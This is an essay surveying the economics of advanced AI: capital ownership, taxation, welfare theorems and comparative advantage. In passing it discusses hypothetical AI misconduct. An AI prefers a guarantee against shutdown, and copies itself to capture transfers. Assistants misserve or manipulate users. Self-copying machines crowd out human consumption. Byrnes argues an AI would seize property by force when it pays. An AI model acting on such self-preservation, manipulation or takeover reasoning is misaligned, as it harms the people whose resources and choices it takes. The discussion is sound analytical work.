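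In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein make a similar proposal but argue for it differently. They argue that under present law, people and AIs are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does best by disabling the other first, although both would be better off at peace. They propose letting AIs make contracts, own property and sue, so that small repeated trades would give both sides something to lose. That works only while people have something to sell, whereas Assadi's argument is meant to hold when people live entirely off what they own.

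If AIs can own capital, however, they may end up with nearly all of it. Mowshowitz expects the best returns to go to AIs that someone has instructed to seek them. People could keep all the property they started with and still own a negligible share of the economy.

### Will the asset still earn an income?

Trammell and Patel's argument also requires machines to stay profitable however many there are. The economist Brian Albrecht examines this requirement in Economic Forces' *Will AI Prove Piketty Right?* (2026). Savers add machines only while the return covers depreciation and pays them for waiting. If machines lose 30% of their value each year and savers want 3%, $100 of machines must produce at least $33 a year. Capital can accumulate without limit only if machines always produce that much. If a shortage of land or energy eventually pushes their output below $33, accumulation stops, perhaps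 with 70% or 80% of income going to capital and the rest to workers.

Korinek and Suh's growth formula contains the same condition. With Albrecht's numbers, an economy keeps growing if its machines produce half their value each year, but not if they produce 30%.

Most of Albrecht's 30% comes from obsolescence. The faster AI improves, the sooner existing chips lose their value, so he thinks rapid progress partly undercuts investors' returns. But progress also raises the yield on new machines. Suppose a $100 machine produces $50 a year, and next year an identical machine costs $75. The first buyer has lost $25, but the next buyer earns a yield of 67% instead of 50%. Obsolescence alone therefore needn't stop accumulation, and a scarce input that machines can't replace is a more serious obstacle.

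Albrecht adds that workers' share of income could also fall to zero if machines were perfect substitutes for people, because labour would be worthless. In Restrepo's model, though, these workers still earn what the compute to replace them would cost, and their share falls to zero only because compute keeps growing. This outcome therefore also depends on unlimited accumulation.

Inequality could still become enormous without it. If workers received 20% of income, all earned the same wage, and a tiny group owned all the capital, the Gini coefficient would be about 0.8.

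Albrecht's argument is a stronger objection to the proposed tax. If savers insist on the same return after tax, a tax on capital makes them build fewer machines until the return before tax rises enough to make up for it. Workers then have fewer machines to work with and earn less. Coordinating the tax worldwide doesn't prevent this, because savers can consume more instead of moving their money. After full automation there would be few wages left to reduce, and the tax would slow growth instead. The case for the tax is therefore weakest during the transition, when workers still earn much of their living from wages.

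Even if capital as a whole earns a high return forever, the capital that somebody already owns may not. One AI researcher compares human owners after AGI to the landed aristocrats of the eighteenth century, who lost their dominance within a century or two, often without any violence. The aristocrats owned most of the capital of their day and had great political influence, and industrialisation needed a lot of capital. But the highest returns came from factories and railways rather than farmland. Many of these businesses began small and grew by reinvesting their own profits, so outsiders had little chance to buy in early. Landlords also couldn't tell how much a site was worth to a manufacturer, so they couldn't charge enough rent to capture the gain.

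An index fund, which tries to own a little of everything, would only partly protect an investor's share of the economy as new industries replace old ones. It holds companies that have already listed their shares, so it misses most of the growth before then. Even if the original owners capture 99% of the new wealth each time new industries replace old ones, their share of the economy falls to 37% after a hundred such rounds. If they capture half, it falls below 0.1% after ten.

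Suppose the economy's assets grow a hundredfold in value, while the share that ordinary investors can buy falls from 80% to 8%. Before and after the change, one investor owns 1% of the assets open to ordinary investors, through an index fund.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Value of all assets | 100 | 10,000 |
| Part open to ordinary investors | 80 | 800 |
| Value of her holding | 0.8 | 8 |
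| Her share of all assets | 0.8% | 0.08% |

Her wealth in money terms has grown tenfold, but her share of the economy is a tenth of what it was. Her fund has worked as intended, since it tracks only the part of the economy that it can buy. She could not tell from a statement showing a tenfold gain that she had fallen behind.

The growth of private firms since 2000 is a small step in this direction, but Trammell and Patel mention forces that could reverse it. Listed companies can own parts of private ones, and AI might make private firms easier to value or small savings easier to pool. They suggest governments could help by making it cheaper for fast-growing firms to list their shares.

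The historical comparison also has a gap. The aristocrats lost their position to other people, so humanity as a whole still owned everything. For humanity to share their fate, wealth would have to pass to something that isn't human. Kulveit describes a case in which a ban on AIs owning property wouldn't prevent this. A rich philanthropist sets up a foundation to advance science and has AIs run it, because he thinks human trustees would be less reliable. The foundation keeps the rights to its discoveries and reinvests what it earns. The AIs do exactly what he asked, and the law recognises the foundation as the owner of its assets. But no human receives any of the income or can redirect it, not even the founder if he changes his mind.

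Such a foundation could grow very large. American law requires many foundations to spend 5% of their assets a year, but Trammell and Patel expect this rule to have almost no effect when returns are many times higher. If capital earns 45% a year, as in the AK example, a foundation that spends only the required 5% grows at 40%. Households that spend half their returns grow their wealth at 22.5%. A foundation that starts with 1% of the households' wealth overtakes them in about 35 years. Statistics on who owns capital could look reassuring throughout if they counted the foundation's assets as people's wealth because people had set it up.

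### What can the income buy?

The index investor with a tenfold gain can buy ten times as much of anything whose price hasn't changed. But she can afford only a tenth as much of a particular stretch of coast as before if its price has risen a hundredfold along with the economy. How much her lost share matters therefore depends on what she wants to buy.

Rudolf's *By default, capital will matter more than ever after AGI* (2024) argues that money will become more useful for getting things done. Talent is hard to buy today because the best people are rare, hard for outsiders to recognise, and often unwilling to work on somebody else's project. Samuel Langley had generous funding to build an aeroplane, but the Wright brothers, who owned a bicycle shop, built one first. Once AIs outperform the best people, anyone can run as many copies of the best AI as they can pay for. People with money will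 then be able to turn it directly into science, companies and political influence, while people without it will lose their main way of competing with them.

Workers would also lose their influence over governments. A state that needs skilled workers has reason to educate them, keep them healthy and listen when they strike. If AIs run the economy and the army, the state can ignore workers without becoming weaker. Rudolf doesn't expect this to make people poor, since the economy may be rich enough to support everybody. His best case is a "much richer Norway", where wealth comes from AI instead of oil and everyone lives well, but nobody born without capital can change anything important. People's position in society would depend on what their families owned before AGI.

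Others think relative wealth will matter less when everyone has plenty. Scott Alexander's *You Have Only X Years To Escape Permanent Moon Ownership* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026) makes fun of well-paid people in Silicon Valley who are afraid of missing their last chance to get rich. Alexander tells them that even if a few oligarchs capture everything, the worst they face is being given a terraformed moon by one of them. In Stratechery's *AI and the Human Condition*, Ben Thompson asks why it should matter who owns the robots if robots can satisfy every material desire. A commenter on Rudolf's essay can't think of much to do with a whole planet that couldn't be done with half of one.

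This view fits wants that have a ceiling, like those in the quartets example. Going from 1,000 units of a good to a million raises utility by only about a thousandth. If all wants were like this, someone who owned a galaxy would be barely better off than someone with a comfortable pension.

Some wants may have no limit. Another commenter answered that a whole planet is better than half of one if the extra energy would let him live twice as long. Others would pay to become more intelligent. People who want to shape the future, for selfish or generous reasons, can always use more resources. New goods would keep giving the rich more to enjoy, as they have since the Rothschilds' time. Thompson himself accepts that people compare what they have with what others have, though he hopes they will find it easier to ignore oligarchs in distant galaxies than those they see on Instagram.

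The best argument for not worrying about inequality is that comfort would cost so little. If output per person grows a hundredfold and all of it goes to the owners of machines, a 1% tax on it, shared equally, would give everyone today's average income. Mowshowitz says he would happily accept a thousand times his present wealth and a life without ageing, even if other people owned galaxies. But he would accept this only under a stable political order, because great wealth soon turns into power.

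Rudolf's case is strongest on that condition. The 1% would cost little, but people with neither capital nor useful labour could not insist on it. They would depend on laws made while they still had influence, or on the kindness of the owners. Rudolf notes that only about 13% of the world's population lives in liberal democracies, so most people would start with weak legal protection. Alexander's gift of a moon depends on rich people keeping their promises to give money away despite an enormous change in culture, and one of Rudolf's readers doubts that they will.

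Owners may also need the poor to be content. A reader of *Dos Capital* objected that Mowshowitz treats the security of property and the extent of inequality as separate questions. When many people have no stake in the existing order, they tend to stop upholding it, and property titles that looked permanent become worthless. This would give the very rich a selfish reason to share, though Trammell and Patel point out that the future could be different if owners had an army of robots that obeyed them without needing anyone's support.

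## Who counts as a consumer, and can preferences be taken as given?

In standard economic models, production ends with a person consuming something, however unequal wealth becomes. One firm buys a robot to make steel, another buys the steel to make cars, and somebody drives the cars. Profit matters there only because a firm's owners can spend it. If an AI owned assets and spent the income on its own goals, some chains of production would never reach a person, and economists would have to decide how to classify the AI's spending.

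### Consumption, investment or a cost?

Suppose an economy produces 100 units of output in a year. People consume 60, and AI systems use the other 40 for their own ends, such as calculations about prime numbers that no human wants. Consumption is 60 or 100 depending on how statisticians record the 40, and their choice can also change GDP.

| How statisticians record the 40 | Consumption | Investment | GDP |
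|---|---|---|---|
| As consumption | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| As investment | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| As a cost of producing the other 60 | 60 | 0 | 60 |

Calling the 40 a cost of production implies that people could not have had their 60 without it. Calling it investment implies that it should raise later output. Calculations that only satisfy an AI's curiosity are not needed to produce the 60 and do not raise later output. If statisticians recorded them as investment, they would add 40 to the capital stock every year and wrongly find that capital was becoming less productive. Consumption is the better label, provided that an AI can have wants.

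Today's rules would usually leave consumption at 60. The United Nations' *Use of income accounts*, a draft chapter of the 2025 international standard for national accounts, defines consumption goods as those that households, governments, certain non-profits or the central bank use to satisfy individual wants or the community's collective needs. Ordinary companies cannot consume under this definition, so when one buys electricity or food, statisticians record the purchase as an input or as pay in kind for employees. Another draft chapter, *Digitalisation*, classes AI systems as a special type of software, which makes them assets.

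Under these rules, whether spending counts as consumption depends partly on who legally does it. Some research by non-profits can count because it may benefit the whole community. If an AI-run foundation like the one Kulveit imagines did the calculations, part of the 40 might therefore be consumption. If a parliament declared that AIs were households, consumption would rise from 60 to 100 with no change in production.

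Whether to count AIs as consumers matters more as their share of the economy grows. If output rose from 100 to 1,000 while people's consumption rose from 60 to 66, total consumption would grow tenfold with the AIs included and by 10% without them.

Many predictions of the standard models don't depend on who counts as a consumer. In Restrepo's model, labour's share of income falls because compute grows, whoever uses the output. An AK economy with a given saving rate grows just as fast if the machines own themselves. But fast growth implies little about people's living standards if most of the output could stay in a machine economy that buys nothing from them.

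### Models that decide openly who counts

In *Public Finance in the Age of AI*, Korinek and Lockwood are explicit about whose consumption counts. In one of their models, an AI owns all the capital in an AK economy and spends some of the output on its own goals, which social welfare excludes. The government taxes what is left and gives the revenue to people, who have no other income. They compare the tax to a harvest, because taking more now leaves less capital to grow.

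Suppose the AI starts the year with 100 units of capital, which grow to 125 by the end. It spends 4% of this, or 5 units, on its own goals. The government then taxes the remaining 120 units at 4%, which gives people 4.8 units to consume and leaves the AI with 115.2 to start the next year. If people value next year's utility at 96% of this year's, 4% is the best tax rate in the basic version of the model, however productive the AI is and whatever its goals are. If people's marginal utility falls faster as they get richer (η = 2 instead of 1), the best rate in this example is about 11%.

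Korinek and Lockwood don't calculate the best tax rate if the AI's utility counted as much as people's, but it can be derived from their equations. If the AI and people discounted the future equally, the rate in the basic version of their model would be about 2% instead of 4%. Facts about production can't determine which rate is right.

*Some Simple Economics of AGI* represents the choice with a number, λ. It defines social welfare as people's utility from consumption plus λ times the utility of the resources that AI agents absorb without serving human intentions. If λ is 0, which the paper calls the parasite view, the 40 units are a pure loss. The successor view sets λ to 1 and treats AIs as humanity's descendants and the 40 units as their inheritance. On that view, it would be acceptable for human consumption to fall to zero if the AIs gained enough from it.

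However, a single number is too crude for this. The resources include work on software with hidden faults, which may be no more useful to an AI than to a person. Someone who believes that AIs count as consumers would still have to ask whether any AI wanted what those resources produced.

A modeller can also call something a consumer without believing that its welfare matters. In *A General Equilibrium Theory of Orchestrated AI Agent Systems* (2026), the producers are AI agents and the consumer is the firm that coordinates them. The paper has versions of both welfare theorems, economists' main formal results about what markets can achieve, but an efficient outcome in this model is one that serves the firm.

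### The First Welfare Theorem

According to the First Welfare Theorem, a competitive market economy is Pareto efficient, meaning that no feasible change could make somebody better off without making somebody else worse off. The theorem has several conditions. Everything that people care about must have a price, and no buyer or seller can be big enough to influence prices. People must have definite preferences and know what they are buying. Their actions must not affect others except through the market, unless a price or rule accounts for the effect. There must always be some small change in what a person buys that would make her better off.

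The proof is by contradiction. Suppose another allocation would be better for Ann and no worse for anyone else. Ann's new bundle of goods must cost more than she can afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one. If it were cheaper, they could have bought it and spent the change on something that left them better off. The new allocation therefore costs more in total than the present one. But competing firms already produce the most valuable output they can at market prices, so the economy can't supply anything that costs more.

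Pareto efficiency doesn't require a fair distribution. An economy in which one person owns everything can be efficient if sharing any of it would make that person worse off.

Whether an allocation is efficient also depends on whose gains and losses count. In the example above, suppose 10 units could be moved from the AIs to people without any other harm. If the AIs don't count, nobody who counts would lose, so the 60–40 split is inefficient. But if the AIs count and would be worse off without the 10 units, the split may be efficient, even though the goods and technology are the same.

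### Perrier's restatement

Perrier (2026), in *Post-AGI Economies*, restates the theorem so that these choices are explicit. Before trade begins, someone assigns each artificial system to one of four categories:

- A tool does what its technology dictates and has no welfare of its own.
- A delegate makes choices for somebody else, called its principal, and doesn't count itself.
- An agent counts because it directs its own economic activity.
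- A welfare subject counts because of what it is, for example if it is conscious, whether or not it makes economic decisions.

People always count as consumers, but Korinek and Lockwood's AI doesn't fit well into any of the four categories of tool, delegate, agent and welfare subject. It pursues its own goals, which rules out the first two, and it has no weight in social welfare, which rules out the others. Perrier allows modellers to treat systems that aren't consumers as part of production or of the surrounding institutions. That may be the best place for this AI, though it seems an odd way to describe a system that owns all the capital.

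Welfare in Perrier's model depends on rights and institutions as well as goods. Two people who eat the same dinner can have different welfare if one chose it freely and an app manipulated the other into ordering it. Perrier writes each person's welfare as W(x, r, s), where x is the goods she has, r is her rights, such as the right to decide for herself, and s is the state of the institutions that govern things like liability, manipulation and checks on quality.

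When a consumer delegates a choice, the one who chooses is no longer the one whose welfare matters. For each option, the gap between the delegate's score, U, and the principal's welfare, W, is D = U − W. Suppose a woman would get 10 units of welfare from a train holiday and 7 from a cruise. Her AI assistant scores the train at 9 and the cruise at 11, so it books the cruise and she loses 3. D is −1 for the train and 4 for the cruise. Perrier proves that her loss can't exceed the difference between these two gaps, which is 5.

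The size of the gap therefore matters less than how it varies from one holiday to another. An assistant that overrated every holiday by 5 would still book the right one. The calculation requires a common scale for the assistant's score and the woman's welfare, which is hard to find in practice.

Perrier's theorem has seven conditions.

| | Condition | What could happen otherwise |
|---|---|---|
| (i) | People settle who counts, or a procedure for deciding it, before trade begins | Whether an outcome is efficient depends on when somebody asks |
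| (ii) | Every right that affects welfare has a price, an assigned holder or legal protection | People lose privacy without anyone having to pay for it |
| (iii) | Each delegate wants what its principal wants, or faces a charge that makes it choose as if it did | An assistant books the wrong holiday |
| (iv) | Nobody can manipulate others' beliefs, wants or freedom to choose without paying for it or obeying rules on it | A firm sells a cheap service that makes its users crave more of it |
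| (v) | Prices or institutions take account of where things come from, how good they are, who is liable and whether the AI involved is aligned | Real and fake certificates sell for the same price |
| (vi) | Nobody can influence prices, everyone who counts gets the best they can afford, and tools do only what technology dictates | A company that buys most of the world's chips drives up their price |
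| (vii) | Small changes have small effects on welfare, and everyone who counts could always gain from some small change in what they buy | An owner who wants nothing more sits on wealth that others could use |

If all seven conditions hold, the theorem's old proof works with rights added to the list of goods. But the conditions require every troublesome matter to have a price, have an assigned holder or stay fixed, and the theorem doesn't show how anyone could bring that about.

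Perrier recommends using the theorem as a diagnostic, since whichever condition fails shows what needs repair. If a condition fails, the theorem no longer guarantees efficiency, though the outcome may still be efficient. Perrier's definition of efficiency also holds institutions fixed, so an outcome can be efficient even if better laws would make everybody better off. Perrier also points out that an allocation that is efficient under one assignment of who counts "may be dominated under another". The theorem doesn't determine which assignment is right, and Perrier doesn't claim that any current AI counts.

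One objection is that economists have long studied these problems, including employees with their own agendas, harms that prices don't reflect, and goods whose quality buyers can't see. Perrier agrees, but argues that AGI will make such problems much more common because delegates will be cheap, companies will be able to engineer people's wants, and AI will produce things faster than anyone can check them. This forecast is plausible, but the theorem gives no evidence for it.

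### When assistants do the shopping

*An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) considers what happens to prices when AI assistants do much of the buying. Assistants could compare every offer with almost no effort, which would bring real markets closer to the ideal markets in the theorem. But people can't specify everything they want in advance, so the assistants will make mistakes.

If a million AI assistants make small, independent mistakes that average out to zero, prices will hardly change. Some people will get the wrong holiday, but the price of cruises will still reflect how much people want them. If most of the assistants run on the same model and share a bias towards one marketplace, their mistakes won't cancel out, and prices will partly reflect that bias.

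Hadfield and Koh cite a model in which biased assistants can leave consumers better off overall. The assistants make some wrong purchases, but their mistakes change demand in a way that leads sellers to lower their prices.

In a model by Ely and Szentes, machines can make either consumer goods or copies of themselves. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than the others, and buyers can't reliably tell them apart. In every stable outcome, the mutants take over until machines make only machines and human consumption falls to zero. The First Welfare Theorem fails, although the economy still has markets and prices. The result depends on buyers being unable to identify the mutants, so better inspection could prevent it.

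### Why economists take preferences as given

All of this assumes that people have definite preferences, which assistants may serve well or badly. Economists seldom ask where those preferences come from. Lionel Robbins defined economics in 1932 as the study of how people use scarce means to pursue given ends. On that definition, where the ends come from is a question for other disciplines.

George Stigler and Gary Becker gave a more practical reason in their 1977 article *De Gustibus Non Est Disputandum*. If economists can assume that tastes have changed, they can account for any behaviour, so the assumption doesn't explain anything. Stigler and Becker proposed treating tastes as stable and looking for changes in prices, incomes or skills. For example, someone who listens to more and more classical music may have become better at listening, so that each hour gives her more enjoyment even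 though her tastes haven't changed.

An economist could give the same explanation for an AI that teaches people to enjoy opera. The explanation is less convincing if the AI changes what someone chooses without teaching her anything or improving her skills.

Fixed preferences also let economists infer what people want from what they choose, a method called revealed preference. If a shopper can afford either a week's coffee or a week's tea and buys the coffee, she presumably prefers coffee. If she can afford both again the next week and buys the tea, no fixed ranking of the two explains both choices.

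An economist who sees both weeks can tell that something has changed. But if an AI had shaped the shopper's tastes since childhood so that she bought tea every week, her choices would be perfectly consistent. The method tests only whether choices are consistent, so it can't show whether her wants are her own.

A tea company can predict sales without knowing why people like tea, but the reason matters for judging whether people are better off. Suppose an AI persuades a shopper to switch from coffee to tea. She is better off by her new ranking of the two drinks and worse off by her old one, and the First Welfare Theorem doesn't determine which ranking to use. Some critics would judge economies by whether people flourish rather than whether they get what they want.

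### A five-year-old among adults

Kulveit compares people living among AGIs to a five-year-old living among adults. The child has real preferences, but her parents can usually change them, sometimes by force or tricks but more often by pointing out consequences, working out what she would want if she understood more, or taking her somewhere new. She knows much less than they do, which would make her easy to exploit. She also tends to adopt their religion and their feelings about their country without noticing there was a choice.

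The law therefore gives children special protection. Adults may try to change what a child likes to eat, but they may not exploit her in more serious ways. Kulveit suggests that people may need similar protection from AGIs. In that case, he argues, economists could no longer start from the classical liberal assumption that people are the best judges of their own interests. He asks readers to imagine a macroeconomics of children aged ten and under.

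The comparison with a child shows how someone's preferences could change without anyone lying to her or forcing her. But adults are in some ways better protected than a child, because they have settled habits, can compare advice from several sources, and already live with advertisers who know more about persuasion than they do. In other ways, people among AGIs would be worse off. Most parents love their children, whereas an AI might serve a company that profits from its users' dependence. Children also grow up, while the gap in ability between people and AGIs might keep widening.

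AI has already begun to shape preferences on a small scale. Perrier cites research on AI conversations that persuade voters and on flattering chatbots that make people more dependent on them. These findings make it harder to treat preferences as fixed by nature, though they don't show that AI can make people want anything at all.

Economists do have models of how preferences form, though they rarely use them in work on AGI. Alberto Bisin and Thierry Verdier developed the best-known one around the year 2000. In their model, parents try to pass on a cultural trait, such as a religion, and succeed with a probability d that depends on how hard they try. If they fail, the child copies a role model chosen at random from the population. When a fraction q of the population has the trait, a child whose parents have it will acquire it with probability

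d + (1 − d)q

Parents in a minority try harder to pass on their trait, because a random role model is less likely to share it. This helps explain why small religious and ethnic groups can survive for centuries among much larger ones.

Bisin and Verdier's model doesn't include AI, but it is easy to add. Suppose there are two groups of equal size, A and B, and parents in each pass on their culture with probability 0.4. Without AI, the groups' shares of the population stay the same. Now suppose that half of all role models are AIs, all with A's culture. In the next generation, 65% of people belong to A, and after five generations about 92% do, without anyone being forced to convert. The change would be slower if parents in B responded by trying harder, as the original model predicts. An economist who measured preferences at any one date would still find them definite.

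One reply to Kulveit is that people could still judge their own interests, as liberalism assumes, if they were protected from things that can take over their wants. Most modern societies already restrict gambling, addictive drugs and other such things, but leave people free to make most other choices. The same approach could work if AGI made more protection necessary. Economists already make a similar allowance for children. They assume that parents make a child's important decisions, and still treat the family as an ordinary buyer of food and housing.

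This reply is persuasive as long as people can recognise manipulation and stop it. Perrier's condition (iv) requires much the same protection. But manipulation is hard to distinguish from legitimate influence, since a good teacher and a skilled manipulator can both change what someone wants. If people needed an AI to tell the difference, they would have to trust it to police other AIs.

### Redistribution among beings that can copy themselves

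An economy usually has many Pareto efficient allocations, some far more equal than others. According to the Second Welfare Theorem, a government can reach any of them by transferring wealth and then letting people trade. Many economists therefore advise governments to reduce inequality through taxes and transfers and leave the rest to markets. Trammell and Patel consider a similar policy, in which everyone receives an equal share of the revenue from a tax.

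The theorem needs stronger conditions than the first one, and the most important is convexity. Roughly, this means that people like mixtures at least as much as extremes and that producing on a huge scale has no special advantage. If a woman would rather live entirely in Rome or entirely in Oslo than split her time between them, no set of prices would lead her to choose the split, even if it were the best the economy could offer her.

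Two months after the first paper, Perrier (2026) asked in a second paper, *Post-AGI Economies*, what the theorem would require in an economy with superintelligent systems. The paper defines this as an economy in which at least one AI far exceeds its institutions' ability to check what that AI does and respond in time.

An AI might not have a single set of preferences. Suppose it can choose between more computing power and a guarantee against shutdown. It takes the computing power when it manages a company and the guarantee when it advises a hospital. No single ranking of the two options explains both choices, so a government that wanted to make this AI better off wouldn't know which to give it. Perrier calls this lack of a single set of preferences "economic preference superposition". The name comes from the finding that neural networks can store more features than they have dimensions, but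 Perrier stresses that the economic idea is a separate hypothesis.

Economists could describe the AI's preferences as depending on its situation. Somebody would still have to decide which situation matters for its welfare, and the AI might be able to arrange its situation to suit itself. Perrier therefore requires a public rule for choosing which preferences count. The rule may choose different preferences in different situations, but under any preferences it chooses, the AI must not prefer something else it could afford to the planned allocation.

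If AIs can copy themselves, it is unclear how many recipients a transfer has. Suppose a government divides a fund equally among 100 people and one AI that counts as a recipient. The AI gets just under 1%. If it makes 99 copies of itself and each one counts, the AIs together get half. An AI might also receive its share and then rewrite itself to want something else, so that the transfer no longer achieves what the government planned. Perrier requires that such changes make no difference to the planned allocation, have a price, or obey rules that the government sets in advance.

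The set of consumers must also stay the same, or follow a rule that selects the same consumers in every relevant situation. Otherwise, the government would be aiming for a different allocation each time.

If no sum would compensate someone for losing control over her own mind, the government has to protect that right directly, because a larger transfer wouldn't help. The theorem requires that nobody can manipulate people's preferences between the transfer and the trade. Suppose a government gives poor families enough money to rent better homes, and an AI persuades them to want something else before they can sign a lease. The transfer went as planned, but the families won't choose the allocation the government was aiming for.

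The remaining two of Perrier's seven conditions concern prices and verification. Prices that support the planned allocation must exist, and convexity matters for this. Institutions must also be able to verify that they have reached the planned allocation, not one that merely looks like it in the data.

Perrier argues that all seven conditions are necessary for the standard proof to certify that prices, transfers and rights lead to the planned allocation. Meeting them doesn't guarantee success, and if one fails, some other method might still achieve the allocation. Some of the conditions follow almost directly from the definitions. For instance, if certifying an outcome means being able to verify it, verification must be necessary.

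Suitable prices are easier to guarantee in an economy with very many small participants. If half of a large population lived in Rome and half in Oslo, the average would be half the time in each city, even though nobody divided her time between them. Perrier proves a general version of this result. It helps little if a few giant AI systems own most of the economy, because there are too few of them for their extreme choices to average out.

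## Do capital and labour remain separate things?

The ease of copying AIs also makes it hard to decide where they belong in a production function. Growth models treat capital and labour separately because machines and workers have always differed in important ways. People can own machines but, where slavery is illegal, not workers. Firms can quickly build more machines if they are profitable, while the number of workers changes about as slowly as the population. A machine stands idle until somebody finds a use for it, whereas a worker can look for a better job or start a business.

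An AGI would combine features of capital and labour. Under present law, people could own it and build more of it, as they do with machines. But like a worker, it could also learn a new trade or found a company without anyone showing it how.

Writers have classified AI in different ways. *Artificial General Intelligence and the End of Human Employment* (2025) treats AGI as capital because firms own it, use it and pay to maintain it. *Evolving the Productivity Equation* (2025) proposes a third factor of production, digital labour, for AI that does thinking work. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) also has a third input, artificial labour, which does workers' tasks, but people own it and can save up to buy more.

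In the simplest model, Y = AK + BL, it makes no difference whether AGI is counted as capital (K) or given its own variable. The economy produces the same amount, and the same owners receive the income. It is a mistake, though, to draw conclusions from the label alone, for example that AGI will raise wages because more capital usually has.

### Slavery and the price of a worker

Slavery had already treated some workers as property. Slaveholders could buy, sell and mortgage people who did the same work as free labourers.

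| | Machine | Free worker | Enslaved worker | AGI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Does the law let somebody own it or them? | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, at present |
| Can numbers grow quickly? | Yes | No | Only by capture or purchase elsewhere | Yes, with enough compute |
| Able to find new kinds of work unaided? | No | Yes | Yes, if the owner allows it | Yes |
| Able to resist the owner? | No | Has no owner | Yes, at great risk | Possibly |

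Alfred Marshall argued in *Principles of Economics* that the difference matters for pay because the supply of free workers does not follow the rules that govern the supply of "a machine, a horse, or a slave". An owner buys a new machine only if it will earn back its cost, and competition stops it from earning much more. Free workers' pay is not tied in this way to the cost of raising them, so as technology improved, wages could rise far above what people needed to survive. If firms can build AGI workers, the price of these workers will tend, like that of machines, towards the cost of making and running them.

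Slavery also affects how GDP is measured. The AI researcher Steven Byrnes points out that food for enslaved workers presumably counted as an input, like fuel for a tractor, whereas food that hired workers buy counts as consumption. If a law turned the enslaved workers into employees, GDP would rise even if they did the same work and ate the same food.

Economists have never had a final list of the factors of production. According to Korinek, the pairing of capital with labour dates only from the Industrial Revolution. Marshall thought that in a sense there were only two factors, nature and man, since people make capital with nature's help. Elsewhere in *Principles of Economics*, he found it useful to count organisation as a separate factor.

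### Does studying economics mislead people about AGI?

Byrnes argued in August 2025 that an economics education makes people worse at thinking about AGI. One of his four reasons is the vocabulary of capital and labour. He thinks economists have separate intuitions about each, formed by long study of economies in which only humans could run a company, and that they apply their intuitions about capital to AGI because it is not human.

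Another is the habit of expecting markets to reach an equilibrium, which his trilemma challenges. He adds two precedents for explosive feedback. A few thousand early humans became eight billion people with an economy of about $80 trillion, and a cyanobacterium, in effect a tiny factory that runs on sunlight, can build a copy of itself in a day. A commenter replied that economists are used to equilibria in which supply and demand both keep growing, as in the AK model.

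Byrnes also objects to using GDP growth as a measure of how much the world is changing. If AI services were very cheap while regulation kept everything else expensive, GDP might hardly change even as daily life became unrecognisable. Trammell's work on new goods shows that this objection would hold even without regulation.

Byrnes's last reason, which he considers the most important, is that economics courses concentrate on trade that benefits both sides. They prove that trade is better than isolation, but not that it is better than robbery. Suppose an AI gains 1 unit a year by trading with people who own 100 units of land and machines. At an interest rate of 5%, trading forever is worth 20 units to the AI. Seizing everything is worth more unless it would lose more than 80 units in the fight. Byrnes says that people who know the history of colonialism immediately ask what AGIs would want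 and who would have the weapons, while economists who think of AGI as capital don't ask, because capital such as an injection-moulding machine doesn't want anything.

Some commenters thought Byrnes had misread economists. They said most economists, like many other academics, doubt that such AI is coming soon. On this view, economists leave out AIs that stage coups because they don't expect AI to be capable of it, and would reason differently if they did. Byrnes answered that timing can't be the whole explanation. He argued that people plan for the climate of 2100, so anyone who expected superintelligence within 50 years would treat it as a central fact about the future. He thinks many economists have never considered AGI as a possibility.

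Two economists in the discussion agreed with Byrnes, and one said that colleagues tend to tacitly assume AI will always be a tool. But Byrnes's evidence is a handful of public statements and his own conversations, which can't show what the profession believes. The economists who model AGI haven't made the mistake about wages that he describes. Restrepo and Korinek both let machines replace people completely in their models, and their results follow from that assumption, whatever they call the machines. Byrnes's point about force applies to them more directly, because they assume that everyone respects property.

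### Comparative advantage when workers can be copied

A common reason for expecting people to keep their jobs is the theory of comparative advantage, which David Ricardo made famous in 1817. It shows that two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. For example, an AI and a woman can both gain from trade even if the AI is better at both writing programs and repairing things.

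| | AI | Woman |
|---|---|---|
| Programs in an hour | 100 | 1 |
| Repairs in an hour | 20 | 2 |
| Programs given up to make one repair | 5 | ½ |

The AI is faster at both jobs, but in the time it takes to do one repair it could write five programs, while she could write only half a program in the time a repair takes her. Both therefore gain if they trade two programs for each repair. An hour of repairs gets her four programs, instead of the one she could have written. The AI gives up two programs for each repair, instead of the five it would have given up by doing the repair itself.

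The AI was willing to pay that much because it could do only one job at a time, and doing repairs would have taken time from programming. If a firm can run another copy of the AI, it will compare the woman's price with the cost of the copy. Even if a copy costs 10 cents an hour, which is more than Byrnes expects AGI to cost, and makes 20 repairs in that time, each repair costs half a cent. The woman can't charge more than that, so her two repairs an hour earn her at most one cent.

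Repairs are still her best choice, since programming would pay only a tenth of a cent an hour. But a ten-hour day of repairs earns her only 10 cents, which won't buy a day's food at today's prices.

In her best job, making repairs, she produces a tenth as much per hour as the AI, so her wage can be at most a tenth of the price of an hour of the AI's time. If chips were so scarce that an hour of AI time cost $1,000, she could earn up to $100 an hour. Comparative advantage explains why she does repairs, but what they pay depends on how scarce compute is. Predicting good wages from comparative advantage therefore assumes that compute will stay scarce. By the same mechanism, wages in Restrepo's model approach the cost of the compute that would replace the worker.

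The theorem still holds, because it implies only that trade leaves people no worse off than isolation. If the woman owns a farm that can feed her, she can ignore the AIs and live as before. But if she rents the land, a company that wants it for solar panels may outbid her. She would then have nothing to eat without trade, so even earning a cent an hour would leave her better off than isolation.

Even small costs of employing her can cancel out the one cent that an hour of her work is worth. Somebody has to explain each job to her and check the result. If an AI manager that costs 10 cents an hour spends six minutes on this for every hour she works, managing her costs that whole cent. A minimum wage or compulsory insurance would have the same effect.

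In the comments on *Applying traditional economic thinking to AGI*, Byrnes imagined an excellent employee called Bob, whose roommate Alice is better at everything. Bob still gets a well-paid job, because the economy can use more than one good employee. A commenter replied that people would be more like Carl, one of the least productive workers, who struggles to find any job even now. Byrnes agreed. He doubted that a superintelligent AI running a company would pay more for a moody seven-year-old than for another copy of itself. People might still find work that appeals to customers because a person does it, but he thinks this can last only if people have another source of income to spend on it.

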